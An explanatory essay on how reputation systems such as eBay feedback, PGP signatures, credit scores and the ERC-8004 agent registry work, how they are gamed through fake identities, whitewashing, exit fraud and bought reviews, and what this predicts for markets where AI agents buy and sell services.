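# Reputation systems, their known failures, and what they predict for markets of AI agents

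## How reputation systems work and what a market of AI agents is

A reputation system collects reports of past conduct, turns them into a record or score, and shows it to those deciding whom to deal with. Online marketplaces use such systems to rate sellers, lenders use them to set loan terms, and users of the encryption program PGP use one to decide whether a key belongs to the person named on it. People have gamed all of them, and economists and security researchers have documented how for more than twenty years.

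Developers are now building reputation systems for AI agents. These agents are software systems built on AI models that carry out tasks and may buy or sell services with little human supervision. An agent that needs a document translated can find another agent that sells translations, pay it, and rate it afterwards. The two may come from different developers and have no history together. The first measurements of how reputation scores work between such agents date from 2026, so much of what can be predicted about these markets still comes from older reputation systems.

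### What a record is for

Someone who buys a used camera online usually pays first and sees the camera days later. The seller knows about defects, such as a scratched lens, that the buyer can't see. Cautious buyers therefore offer less for every camera, which drives away sellers with good ones. The market shrinks, and a growing share of the remaining cameras are bad. The economist George Akerlof set out this argument in 1970. Buyers also face a risk after they pay, because the seller then has little reason to pack the camera carefully or ship it at all.

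*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) explains how a record of past sales works against both problems. The record helps the next buyer know whom to avoid. It also makes cheating costly, because a seller who cheats one buyer loses future business from people who have never met the victim.

Informing and deterring can come apart. A spotless record may be perfectly accurate about a seller who plans to quit next week, and it will deter that seller from nothing. For this reason Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation as a kind of capital. In their model the volume of business that an agent attracts, v(F, M), rises with F, how good its ratings are, and with M, how much evidence stands behind them, so a perfect score from three customers is worth less than the same score from three thousand. At each point the agent can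 work honestly and collect the future income, or take part of the money currently entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Put roughly, reputation keeps the agent honest only while

future business lost + cost of starting again + any penalty > what the agent can take now.

A better record raises both sides of this inequality. It brings more future business, and it also brings more money within reach today.

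### The working parts

Every reputation system needs an identity to attach the record to, reports about that identity, a rule for combining the reports, someone who uses the result to make a decision, and a consequence for the rated party. A weakness in one part can make the others useless. Accurate reports are useless if the rated party can change its name at will, and preventing name changes doesn't help if the party's friends write all the reports. Much therefore depends on who supplies the reports and whether anyone checks them.

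When Resnick and colleagues studied eBay, a user's identity was an account, which the user could replace by registering again and starting from zero. After a completed auction, the buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a line of comment. eBay calculated a seller's score by subtracting the number of distinct users who had left negative ratings from the number who had left positive ones, and showed it on each of the seller's listings. Buyers could see the score when deciding how much to bid, so a seller with a poor score risked losing sales or having to accept lower prices. eBay knew that each auction had taken place because it ran the auctions on its own site, but nobody checked whether the ratings were fair.

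A PGP identity is a cryptographic key with a name and usually an email address attached. Users who are satisfied that a key belongs to the named person report this by signing it with their own key. Each user's software, rather than a company, adds up the signatures, based on which signers the user has told it to trust fully and which only marginally. In OpenPGP, the open version of the system, a key counts as valid once it has one fully trusted signature or enough marginally trusted ones, according to the restatement of the rule in a proposed standard for Ethereum, a public ledger that also runs programs. The user then decides whether to rely on the key, and the owner of a key that fails the test is not believed. Nobody checks how carefully signers confirmed who owns the key. A signature also vouches only for ownership, so a swindler can have a valid key.

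A credit score is tied to a legal person, whom a credit bureau identifies by name, address, date of birth and, in the United States, usually a Social Security number. Banks and card companies send the bureau reports, mostly monthly figures on balances and missed payments. A scoring firm such as FICO turns these into a number that estimates the risk of default, using a formula fitted to the histories of past borrowers. Lenders use the score to approve or refuse a loan and to set the interest rate, so a bad record can cost the borrower money for years. US law lets borrowers check their files and dispute errors, which the bureau must then investigate. The system's main strength is that few borrowers can escape a bad record by changing their identity.

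### What a good record is worth

It is hard to show that buyers pay for reputation, because sellers with long records also tend to write better listings, answer questions faster and stock better goods. A simple comparison of prices can't separate these effects from that of reputation. Resnick and colleagues ran the first randomised field experiment on an internet reputation system. John Swanson, a postcard dealer with a net eBay score above 2,000 and a single negative rating, put together 200 matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards. He randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his own account and the other to one of seven new accounts. He listed the two lots in different weeks and gave each account its own page design, but kept the information, starting price and shipping terms the same. The sales ran for twelve weeks.

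The researchers dropped two pairs because their starting prices didn't match. In the remaining 198 pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. The established account did better in 81 pairs and worse in 58, and the rest were tied or unsold. After accounting for the unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on the median sale of $14.99.

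That figure is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about −1% to almost 19%, and the result counts as statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction. Some of the premium may also have come from old customers who already knew Swanson's service. People who had previously left him feedback accounted for 24% of the bidding on his own account and 11% on the new ones. Still, most of the roughly fifteen earlier studies that Resnick and colleagues survey found that better records bring in more money, though they disagree about how much.

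The researchers say they lack the data to determine whether an 8% premium is enough to keep a seller honest. If a theft costs a seller only the premium, then keeping the $15 for one lot and shipping nothing gains roughly as much as the premium would earn on a dozen later sales. Losing the premium should deter a dealer who plans to sell postcards for years, but it does little to deter one who has decided to leave.

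A smaller follow-up found, more surprisingly, that complaints had no detectable effect on sales. The researchers used fictitious buyer accounts to buy lots from three of the new sellers and left one or two invented complaints for each. In 35 further matched pairs, the sellers without complaints sold 16 lots and the sellers with them sold 14, a difference well within chance. The researchers suspect that buyers looked only at the net score on the listing, which had barely moved, and did not click through to the comments. If so, a bad report hurts only when it is displayed where the person deciding will see it. The follow-up also showed that buying a few postcards was enough to plant false feedback on a site that accepted ratings only after a completed sale.

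### How AI agents find and pay each other

The market for agents' services is young but no longer tiny. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites more than 160 million agent payments through a single protocol, x402, in the year before June 2026, and more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October. (A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can rewrite it.) The number of identities overstates the market's size, since *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most of those registered by May were placeholders.

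Before an agent can buy anything, it has to find a seller. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) handles this with "agent cards", files in which an agent lists its skills and how to reach it. A2A also covers authentication, messages between agents and the stages of a task. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. A server lists the functions and data it offers, and the agent uses the ones it needs. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that a seller can publish such descriptions at its own web address or through a registry, sometimes with prices included. In either case, the description is the seller's own advertisement, and neither protocol gives the buyer a way to tell whether it is true.

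A buying agent can then pay within a web request by using the x402 protocol, named after 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required". The agent asks for a paid resource, and the seller's server replies with the code, a price and payment details. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The server verifies the payment, directly or through an intermediary called a facilitator, settles it on a blockchain, and returns the resource with a receipt. Polygon, a blockchain network with its own facilitators, describes the exchange as two round trips with no sign-up, access key or contract.

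The crypto exchange Coinbase started the x402 protocol in 2025. Payments mostly use stablecoins, tokens whose issuers tie their value to a currency such as the dollar. In July the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a new body to run the protocol, with support for ordinary cards as well as stablecoins. Its 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services.

In the exchange that Polygon describes, the payment settles before the buyer receives anything, so the buying agent is in the same position as the person buying the camera. Its receipt proves that it paid but doesn't show whether the translation was any good.

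### ERC-8004 and the path of one rating

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard meant to supply the missing record. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in August 2025 (*ERC-8004*). It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. It consists of three public registries. Each is a smart contract, a program that is stored on the blockchain and runs the same way for every user.

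The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file with its name, description and service addresses. The number is a token that its owner can transfer. The Reputation Registry holds feedback about agents. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by validators who put down a deposit and rerun the job, or by secure hardware that signs a statement of which program ran. Up to mid-May 2026, Xiong and colleagues saw no working deployment of the Validation Registry on any of the three blockchains, so an agent consulting ERC-8004 could see feedback about other agents but no independent checks of their work.

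Suppose one agent pays another a few cents to summarise a court ruling, and the summary is good. The buyer sends a transaction to the Reputation Registry with the seller's number, a value, and the number of decimal places, so 9550 with two decimals means 95.5. The buyer can also add two free-text tags, such as "quality" or "speed", and link to a file with more detail, which has an optional field for proof of payment.

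The contract takes the reviewer's address from the transaction itself, so nobody can submit a rating under another wallet's address without that wallet's key (Quicknode, *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, 2026). It then checks that the reviewer is neither the owner of the rated agent nor an operator authorised to act for it. The only other checks are on the size and format of the number. If the entry passes, the contract stores the value and tags, and writes the link to a public log. The reviewer can revoke the entry later, which flags it without deleting it, and anyone can attach a response.

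The contract does not check whether the reviewer paid the agent, used it, or had any contact with it. It doesn't open the linked file or require a deposit. An owner who wants to praise their own agent needs only a second wallet. One of the earliest entries, shown in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), was posted the day after launch. It gives an agent 80 points and a compliment about changing the industry, but names no task or payment. Xiong and colleagues found that over 98% of entries declared neither. In this respect the new system is weaker than eBay was twenty years ago, when a rating required a completed auction.

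An earlier, stricter draft of the standard required the selling agent to sign a permission for each client before that client could leave feedback. The draft, on Ethereum's site, states that this would only partly stop fake ratings. A seller can sign permissions for customers it invented, and it could presumably also refuse one to a real customer who seemed likely to complain.

The contract doesn't produce an official score either. It offers a function that averages entries, but whoever calls it has to choose which reviewers to count. The designers intended this, expecting separate services to judge the reviewers and publish their own scores. Quicknode's website, one such service, uses only unrevoked entries that fall between 0 and 100 and carry a tag that looks like a rating, and it gives less weight to feedback from wallets with little history. Another service could calculate a different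 score from the same entries. ERC-8004 therefore supplies two parts of a reputation system, an identity and a place to put reports. It leaves others to combine the reports into a score and buyers to decide how to act on it.

### Four ways to cheat, and what cheap agents change

Most known attacks on reputation systems fall into four types. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to gain influence meant for many independent parties. Whitewashing means escaping a bad record, usually by abandoning an identity and returning under a new one. Exit fraud means building a good record, using the trust it brings for one large theft, and leaving. Reputation laundering means acquiring an unearned good record by buying, borrowing, merging or transferring someone else's.

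Human sellers were doing all of this long before AI agents existed, but agents make it cheaper. An agent's principal, the person or organisation that controls it and could be held to account for it, can create, copy and alter agents for next to nothing.

Creating identities was already easy on eBay, but each of Swanson's seven accounts needed an email address, a page design and weeks of real sales to look like a separate seller. Xiong and colleagues found a single Ethereum transaction that registered 182 agents.

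AI agents can be copied in a way that human sellers can't. A principal can run the same software under a hundred names, so a hundred separate records describe one set of strengths and faults. It can also run a hundred copies under one name, and all of them share that name's score, even copies that no reviewer has dealt with.

Alteration may matter most. Swanson's postcard buyers could assume that the man who had packed the last two thousand orders would pack the next one, but the principal of an AI agent can replace the underlying model or rewrite the agent's instructions overnight. Under ERC-8004, the agent keeps its number through any such change, and customers' ratings of the old software stay attached to the new software.

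## Abandoning a bad record and exploiting a good one

A principal can drop its agent's ERC-8004 number and register a new one instead of altering the agent. This costs little and leaves every complaint attached to the old number. Markets have long countered such whitewashing by giving newcomers little trust until they earn it. This also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, and it does not stop a trusted seller who plans to commit one last fraud and leave for good.

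### Why honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation can survive when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is behind it, so a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer. Each round, a fraction α of the players leave for unrelated reasons and the same number arrive, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average.

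With permanent names, cooperation is easy to sustain. Players can follow a rule of cheating anyone who broke the rule in the last round and cooperating with everyone else. A player who breaks it by cheating then gains 1 point in that round and loses 2 in the next. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone cooperates with newcomers. In theory, the whole population could threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single act of cheating, but then one malicious player or one typing mistake would end all cooperation.

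A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" does work. Veterans with clean records cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. When a clean veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran cheats some of the time. In a large population with few mistakes, the veteran has to cheat with probability 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)], where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, that is about 58% of the time. A player who cheats and starts again as a newcomer can then expect to lose as much as the one point gained by cheating. Real markets have milder versions. Among traders of Magic cards, the person without a record had to mail their card first and hope that the other would do the same.

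The same logic applies to money. Suppose an honest seller earns 10 a period and one fraud brings in an extra 50. If the seller can return under a new name and immediately earn 10 again, the fraud costs nothing. To cancel the gain from fraud, assuming no discounting of future income, sellers with new names must earn nothing for five periods (5 × 10 = 50). Honest newcomers also give up 50, because nobody can tell them apart from returning fraudsters. That is 5% of what a seller could earn over 100 periods and half of what one could earn over 10. A seller who stays only four periods never earns anything. If the fraud brings in 500 instead, the unpaid start must last 50 periods.

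A cleverer rule might seem able to spare the honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in their setting, none can do so to any significant extent. If full cooperation is worth 1 per player per round, then with a large population and rare mistakes the best that any equilibrium can reach is

1 − α/(2 − α),

and paying dues already reaches it. The reason is that veterans must do better than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating once, or somebody will cheat and come back. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans. Making newcomers worse off without benefiting anyone costs more, which is why the proof counts against schemes in which newcomers start with small deals and work their way up. Waiving the dues after a round without cheating doesn't help much either, because in a large population almost every round contains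 a mistake.

The loss is about 5% when a tenth of the players leave each round and almost 18% when three tenths do. The total loss per player hardly changes, staying between half a point and one point however long the player remains. Players bear the dues once, when they enter, so those who leave soon have fewer rounds over which to spread the loss.

### Turnover and short-lived agents

Peer-to-peer networks, in which users share files and bandwidth directly with each other, had the same problem. Some users took without giving, then rejoined under new names when others began to refuse them. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models users who each weigh a private willingness to contribute against the current burden of contributing. In the model, penalizing all newcomers significantly reduced the network's performance only when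 turnover among users was high. The 2006 journal version describes the penalty as effective in many scenarios. So the loss that Friedman and Resnick proved unavoidable can still be small, provided that most participants stay.

Many AI agents will be short-lived, since a developer can start one for a single job and delete it an hour later. If the record belongs to the agent, almost every agent on the market is then a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick prove their results for turnover below 30% a round. Under their formula for the dues, once more than about 38% of players leave each round, the probability with which veterans must cheat newcomers exceeds 1, so even veterans who cheat newcomers every time can't deter cheating. A market of disposable agents would need to attach its records to something that outlasts the job, most obviously the principal.

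Software can also do some of the work that earns a newcomer trust with very little effort. In February 2026 the security company Socket described an AI agent that called itself Kai Gritun. It had joined GitHub, a site where programmers develop open-source software, on 1 February. Within days it had opened 103 pull requests, or proposed code changes, across 95 projects, and 22 of those projects had accepted 23 commits from it. It then emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the PouchDB database. It introduced itself as an autonomous agent, cited its accepted changes elsewhere, and offered to start with small tasks.

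Nothing in that history shows bad intent, and some of the changes may have been useful. The speed matters because project maintainers who treat a long list of accepted changes as a sign of commitment are relying on how long it takes a person to build one. Someone using the name Jia Tan, for example, spent more than two years contributing to xz, a widely used compression tool, before hiding a backdoor in it in 2024.

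Dues deter whitewashing only if a principal has to give up something for each new identity worth about as much as a fraud would bring in. A waiting period alone doesn't require this, because a principal can register a hundred identities today, let them age, and use them up one at a time. Nor does requiring a number of small jobs, because an agent can complete them overnight.

### Fees and names that cannot be replaced

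The simplest way to ensure this is to charge for each identity. An entry fee only transfers money, so in principle the market could collect it and redistribute it to participants. Friedman and Resnick object that people may stay just to collect their share, and that those who expect a short stay will never get their money back. If the operator keeps the fee instead, the fee shuts out people who can't afford it.

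They illustrate this with players who expect to stay ten rounds, worth 10 points in all. Each unit of the fee costs a poor player one point and a wealthy player a hundredth of a point. To deter a wealthy player from gaining 1 point by cheating, the fee has to exceed 100 units, which is ten times what the market is worth to a poor player. Agent markets have a similar spread, so a fee that would deter an agent handling thousands of dollars at a time would exclude one that sells summaries for a few cents.

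*Credit and Anonymity* (Schneider and Taudien, 2024) models lending with and without a fee for opening an account. Borrowers use accounts that have public histories but hide their owners' identities. A new account can borrow little, each repaid loan raises its limit, and an account that defaults can never borrow again. Borrowers repay because a new account would put them back at the lowest limit, so unsecured credit is possible between strangers even when accounts are free. With a fee, the amount a borrower can credibly promise to repay rises in proportion to the fee. If the fees are redistributed among borrowers, the best scheme with fees supports more lending at every stage of a borrower's record than the best scheme without them.

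The free-account version depends on conditions that agents may not meet. Lenders must lend less than the borrower would be willing to repay. Any one lender and borrower would both gain from a bigger loan, but if every pair agreed to one, a good record would lose its value and the threat of losing it would no longer deter borrowers. Sellers competing for new customers face the same temptation, since each would like the others to impose the dues. The model also lets a borrower deal with at most one lender per period, so time spent on a second account is lost to the first, but a principal can avoid that tradeoff by running copies of an agent in parallel.

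Friedman and Resnick prefer another remedy, a name that each person can obtain only once in each "arena", such as one auction site or one group of forums. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity but never learns which name it has approved. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter that only the applicant will see. People can still use ordinary names, but other players cheat anyone who does, so everyone chooses the permanent kind. Cooperation returns to its full level apart from mistakes, and newcomers no longer have to accept being cheated at first. The method fails if people can apply with someone else's identity. For AI agents, the limit would also have to apply to principals, since a principal could otherwise get another name by creating another agent.

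All of these results depend on players not knowing in advance when they will leave, an assumption Friedman and Resnick state in a footnote. A seller who does know can cheat in the last round, whatever a new name costs, because they won't need one. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, by Feldman, Lai and colleagues, lists "traitors" among the main difficulties of such networks, along with free identities and high turnover.

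### What sellers and borrowers did

The clearest evidence from eBay comes from Cabral and Hortacsu's *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, which followed the feedback histories of individual sellers. Their theory predicts that after a first negative rating, a seller has less to protect and makes less effort, so sales and prices fall and further complaints arrive faster. The results in the 2010 published version were broadly consistent with this: sellers' weekly sales had been growing by about 5% before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8% afterwards, and the next negative rating came 25% faster than the first. Sellers may have become careless, as the theory predicts, but buyers may also have been more willing to complain once somebody else had.

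Sellers with worse records were also more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some probably used up their reputations deliberately, taking payment for goods they did not intend to send, while others may have been failing. Cabral and Hortacsu suggest that some returned under new identities, but they can't tell how many because each feedback history covers only one account. The sharp fall in sales seems to conflict with Resnick and colleagues' postcard experiment, in which invented complaints made no detectable difference. But that experiment was small, and in real histories worse service may cause both the complaint and the fall in sales.

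Borrowers can't easily register again, so some try to get accurate negative information removed from their credit reports, which the credit bureau TransUnion calls "credit washing". Commonly, a borrower takes out a loan, stops paying, and then reports that an identity thief took it out. US law requires bureaus to block debts that a consumer identifies in a valid identity-theft report, normally within four business days. The next lender then sees a clean file, and the original lender often absorbs the loss.

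The rule exists because real victims would otherwise be held responsible for a thief's debts for years. It is hard to tell how many claims are false. An industry author in American Banker blames false claims on a 2017 change by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that let people file identity-theft reports without evidence. The author says some banks receive 1,000 to 2,000 disputes a month, of which an estimated 95% or more are bogus, but these figures come from the industry that bears the losses. ProSight, a financial industry association, adds that each bank sees only the claims that name it. A borrower who disowns debts at six banks can therefore look like a genuine victim to each of them.

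Official totals don't separate credit washing from honest complaints. Money reports that the FTC received 1.3 million complaints about credit reports in 2024, up 89% in a year. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) counts 5 million people who complained about the three large credit bureaus to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2025. It also cites an FTC study in which one in five consumers had a verified error in a credit report and one in twenty had a serious one. ProPublica reports that both the CFPB and a House subcommittee found the credit bureaus' filters for third-party complaints so broad that they dismissed legitimate ones. Any market that lets agents dispute bad ratings will face the same tradeoff, because screening out more whitewashers will also mean rejecting some victims of false reports.

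Other fraudsters invent a borrower by combining real and made-up personal details into a synthetic identity. They might use a real Social Security number with a false name and date of birth, for example. According to the Federal Reserve, they then open accounts under this identity, build a positive credit history, sometimes with the help of a stranger's good history, and gain access to larger credit lines. Finally, they borrow up to the limit and disappear, which is known as a "bust-out". Lenders' conventional fraud-detection models may not flag the account beforehand, because its record is good until then. The fraud-detection company FiVerity puts the average theft at $90,000, a figure the Federal Reserve cites in its guidance on reporting this fraud.

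Estimates of losses from synthetic identity fraud vary widely. The Federal Reserve has estimated that US financial institutions lost about $20 billion in 2020. A study backed by Mitek Systems, which sells identity checks, estimates losses on unsecured credit at $1.8 billion for the same year and $2.94 billion for 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*. The second estimate covers a narrower category, but the crime is also hard to count because there is no real borrower to complain and, as the Federal Reserve notes, many lenders record the loss as an ordinary bad debt. The Boston Fed's *Synthetic identity fraud* explains that generative AI now makes these identities quicker to create and more convincing.

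On darknet markets, hidden websites that sell mostly drugs for cryptocurrency, victims of exit fraud have no legal recourse. Market operators typically hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. This protects the buyer from the seller, but it leaves the operator holding everyone's money, and the more people trust a market, the more money it holds. In 2015 the operators of Evolution vanished with customers' bitcoin, worth about $12 million by common estimates. In 2019, according to US prosecutors, the operators of Wall Street Market took about $11 million from escrow and users' accounts. Sellers have done the same on a smaller scale. Some markets let sellers with long, clean records receive payment before delivery, so such a seller could collect a last round of orders and send nothing.

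In both the bust-out and the exit scam, victims lost so much because they had relied on a good record. Lenders had raised the credit limit, and buyers had stopped insisting on escrow.

### When a better record makes fraud more tempting

The model by Gatta and colleagues shows when this becomes a problem. An agent's business, v(F, M), depends on its score F and the depth of evidence M. Both run from 0 to 1, and an agent with zero for either gets no business. F and M adjust gradually to the agent's current behaviour, so a record takes time to build.

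In each period, honest work earns a fee f on every unit of business. Fraud captures a share θ of the money that customers have entrusted to the agent, and costs a fixed amount κR for starting again. The market may also demand a stake of κS per unit of business, which the agent loses if it commits fraud. Locking up that money costs an honest agent something too, because it could have earned a return elsewhere. If that return is a per unit of stake, then

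payoff from fraud = (θ − κS)v − κR

honest income = fv − aκSv − cost of effort.

After a fraud, the agent starts again with a very poor record. After honest work, it keeps its record and faces the same choice in the next period, with future income discounted by a factor β. A better record raises v, which appears in both lines.

Suppose an agent could steal 80% of what it handles (θ = 0.8), earns a 5% fee (f = 0.05), pays 0.1 to start again, and for now has no stake. The table ignores the cost of effort and the small income a fraudster could earn after returning, and it assumes the honest agent's record stays constant. Honest income then adds up to fv/(1 − β).

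| Business v | One fraud | All honest income, β = 0.90 | All honest income, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

For a patient agent (β = 0.95), honesty always pays more than fraud, and the gap widens as the agent's record improves, which is how people usually expect reputation to work. For a less patient agent (β = 0.90), honesty pays more at first, but fraud pays more once business reaches about a third of the maximum, so the agent is honest while it is small and defrauds its customers after it becomes successful.

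Gatta and colleagues prove a general version for records that change slowly. Without a stake, the temptation to commit fraud grows with the record when θ(1 − β) is greater than f, and shrinks with it when θ(1 − β) is less than f. With the numbers above, the two are equal at β = 0.9375. They note that β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, because the next fee comes sooner. A principal who expects a better model to replace its agent within weeks would presumably have a low β, however good the ratings.

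### How large a stake would have to be

A stake changes the sum because the agent loses it along with its name. To find a first estimate of the size, compare the two choices over a single period and leave out the cost of effort. Fraud beats honesty by

(θ − κS)v − κR − (fv − aκSv) = [θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR.

This gap is widest for the agent with the best possible record, whose business is v(1,1). Setting it to zero for that agent and solving for the stake gives

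κS = [θ − f − κR/v(1,1)]/(1 − a).

With θ = 0.8, f = 0.05, κR = 0.1, v(1,1) = 1 and a = 0.02, the agent would have to deposit 0.65/0.98, or about 66 cents, for every dollar of business it handles. At that level fraud brings in 0.8 − 0.66 − 0.1, or about 0.04, the same as a period of honest work. An agent with less than about 13% of the maximum business would need no stake, since the fixed cost of starting again exceeds what it could gain.

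The one-period formula leaves out the effort of honest work and the agent's future income. Effort makes fraud more attractive by comparison, so if honest work costs 0.02 a period, the required stake rises to 0.68. Future income lowers the stake, and its effect is much larger. When all later fees are counted, the less patient agent in the table needs a stake of about 0.25, and the patient one needs none. A market that used the formula would probably demand too large a stake.

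It could also require too little, because the model assumes that an agent that commits fraud always loses its stake. In practice, someone has to establish the fraud first. If fraud were established only half the time, the same one-period calculation would require a stake of about 1.35 times the value handled. Friedman and Resnick had this problem in mind when they considered bonds as an alternative to entry fees. A bond, unlike an entry fee, needs an authority to decide who has misbehaved.

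Stakes are also expensive for honest agents. If an agent forgoes a 2% return on a stake of 0.66 per unit of business, the deposit costs 0.013 per unit, more than a quarter of the 5% fee. Gatta and colleagues show that when this return is high relative to the agent's impatience (a greater than 1 − β), a bigger stake can increase the busiest agents' temptation to commit fraud. In the limit where records barely change, a bigger stake never makes fraud pay at a record where honesty paid before, as long as the deposit costs less than the fee earns. They leave open what happens when the deposit costs more than that, where the stake could encourage the fraud it is meant to deter. Paying interest on the deposit, or accepting assets with few other uses, reduces the problem.

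To test the theory for records that change faster, they solved the full model numerically, in some runs on a 300-by-300 grid of scores and depths. The inputs, including a theft share of 0.7 and a fee of 0.06, were illustrative and not taken from any market. Larger stakes and more patience generally reduced the range of records at which fraud is profitable. In one set of runs with slow-moving records and β = 0.9, raising the stake from 0 to 0.3 eliminated that range, whereas the one-period formula gives a required stake of 0.61 for the same inputs. The simple rule about when temptation grows worked well for slow-moving records. As each new rating counted for more, the rule failed for some combinations of score and depth, and then more widely.

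The model also covers how carefully an agent works while it remains honest. Effort rises with the depth of the record but falls as the score improves, because an agent near the top gains little from a slightly better score. Effort also falls as the stake rises, because the deposit makes extra business less profitable. The prediction about scores is hard to reconcile with evidence from eBay, where Cabral and Hortacsu inferred that sellers made less effort after their records got worse. However, Gatta and colleagues derive the prediction for agents that never consider fraud, and some of those eBay sellers were perhaps already about to leave the market.

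Whether fraud is profitable also depends on how much it damages the old record. When Gatta and colleagues let the agent keep its name with a somewhat lower score, fraud was generally profitable over a wider range of records than when the agent had to start over. A plain average of ratings is close to this lenient case. An agent with 3,000 ratings of 100 that cheats twenty customers, who each rate it zero, still has an average above 99. It doesn't need to abandon its name, and the score gives the next customer almost no warning.

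## Fake raters, fake reviews and fake transactions

An average of 3,000 ratings can hide twenty thefts even if real customers wrote every rating. A principal who can invent customers can fake the ratings instead of earning them. To prevent such a Sybil attack, a system has to verify that two strangers are different parties.

### Why one party can pass as many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied peer-to-peer systems that gave the same data or task to several strangers' computers to limit the harm one dishonest stranger could do. This works only if the strangers are different people. A computer that knows other computers only through their messages can't tell who controls them. Unless it can ask a trusted authority, it must test the strangers itself or rely on those it has already accepted to vouch for the rest.

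A test has to require something that one machine can't do under two names at once, such as answering within a very short time, storing a large amount of random data, or solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But some machines are much more powerful than others. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system wants to admit can present ρ identities. For example, if a puzzle is easy enough for a phone, someone with a thousand times a phone's computing power can pass as a thousand phones.

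The system also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can pass one test, then reuse the same machine to pass another under a new name, and repeat this without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data. But then honest participants have to keep most of their disk space filled with test data.

Vouching makes matters worse, because if a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with the weakest possible machine can benefit if honest participants run their tests at different times. It can show a different name to each group of q participants, so with 1,000 honest participants and q = 5, it can get 200 identities accepted.

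Douceur argues that no large open system can meet all these conditions in practice, so the remaining option is an authority that certifies identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this authority has to make sure that nobody gets two certificates, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check, and it has to revoke lost and stolen certificates. This can be slow and expensive. Most marketplaces instead let almost anyone open an account, and some mark reviews from accounts that bought the product.

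### Refunded reviews on Amazon

Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label shows that the reviewer's account paid for the product, but the seller may have paid the reviewer back. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes how this works. A seller advertises a product in a private Facebook group. A member finds it on Amazon by searching for keywords that the seller supplies, because a direct link might give the scheme away. The member buys the product and posts a five-star review. The seller prefers that the member wait ten days before posting and write a long review with photos. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24.

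The seller can pay the refund out of the money from the sale, so it loses only the product, the fees and any commission. Amazon sees a genuine order from an established American account. During these campaigns, the share of a product's reviews labeled "Verified Purchase" rose by about two percentage points, so trusting only verified reviews would not have protected a buyer.

The researchers had assistants pick products from these groups between October 2019 and June 2020. They followed about 1,500 of these products on Amazon, along with 2,714 competing products whose sellers they never saw buying reviews. Few of the 1,500 were new products that sellers were trying to get noticed. Their average rating was slightly higher than their competitors', and many already had a large number of reviews.

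When a seller began buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. In the first two weeks, the average rating in new reviews rose by about 0.11 stars, and estimated sales rose from around 16 units a week to around 20. The rating gain faded within two to four weeks. Sales stayed higher for longer but fell once the seller stopped buying reviews.

Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising around the same time, so these figures can't show that the reviews caused the extra sales. Amazon provided a better test when it deleted many reviews in a short period. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletion missed the boost to their ratings but otherwise behaved like the rest. By comparing the two groups, He and colleagues found that the fake reviews themselves caused a significant increase in sales.

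On Amazon, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70% after fake review campaigns ended, and by more for new products. Some of those reviewers may have been trying to correct an inflated rating rather than describing a terrible product, but they had evidently expected something better. Some economic models imply that fake reviews could be fairly harmless if mainly good sellers buy them as advertising, but the Amazon evidence suggests otherwise.

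Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews for these products, compared with 23% for their competitors, so it could recognise many of the fakes. But the average deleted review had been up for more than 100 days, and half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

### Paid orders on Taobao

On Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, a seller earned one reputation point for each completed order with a good rating, so some sellers paid for fake orders. For *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015), Xu, Liu and colleagues spent two months monitoring five websites that arranged these orders. In that time, more than 11,000 sellers posted at least 219,165 requests for them.

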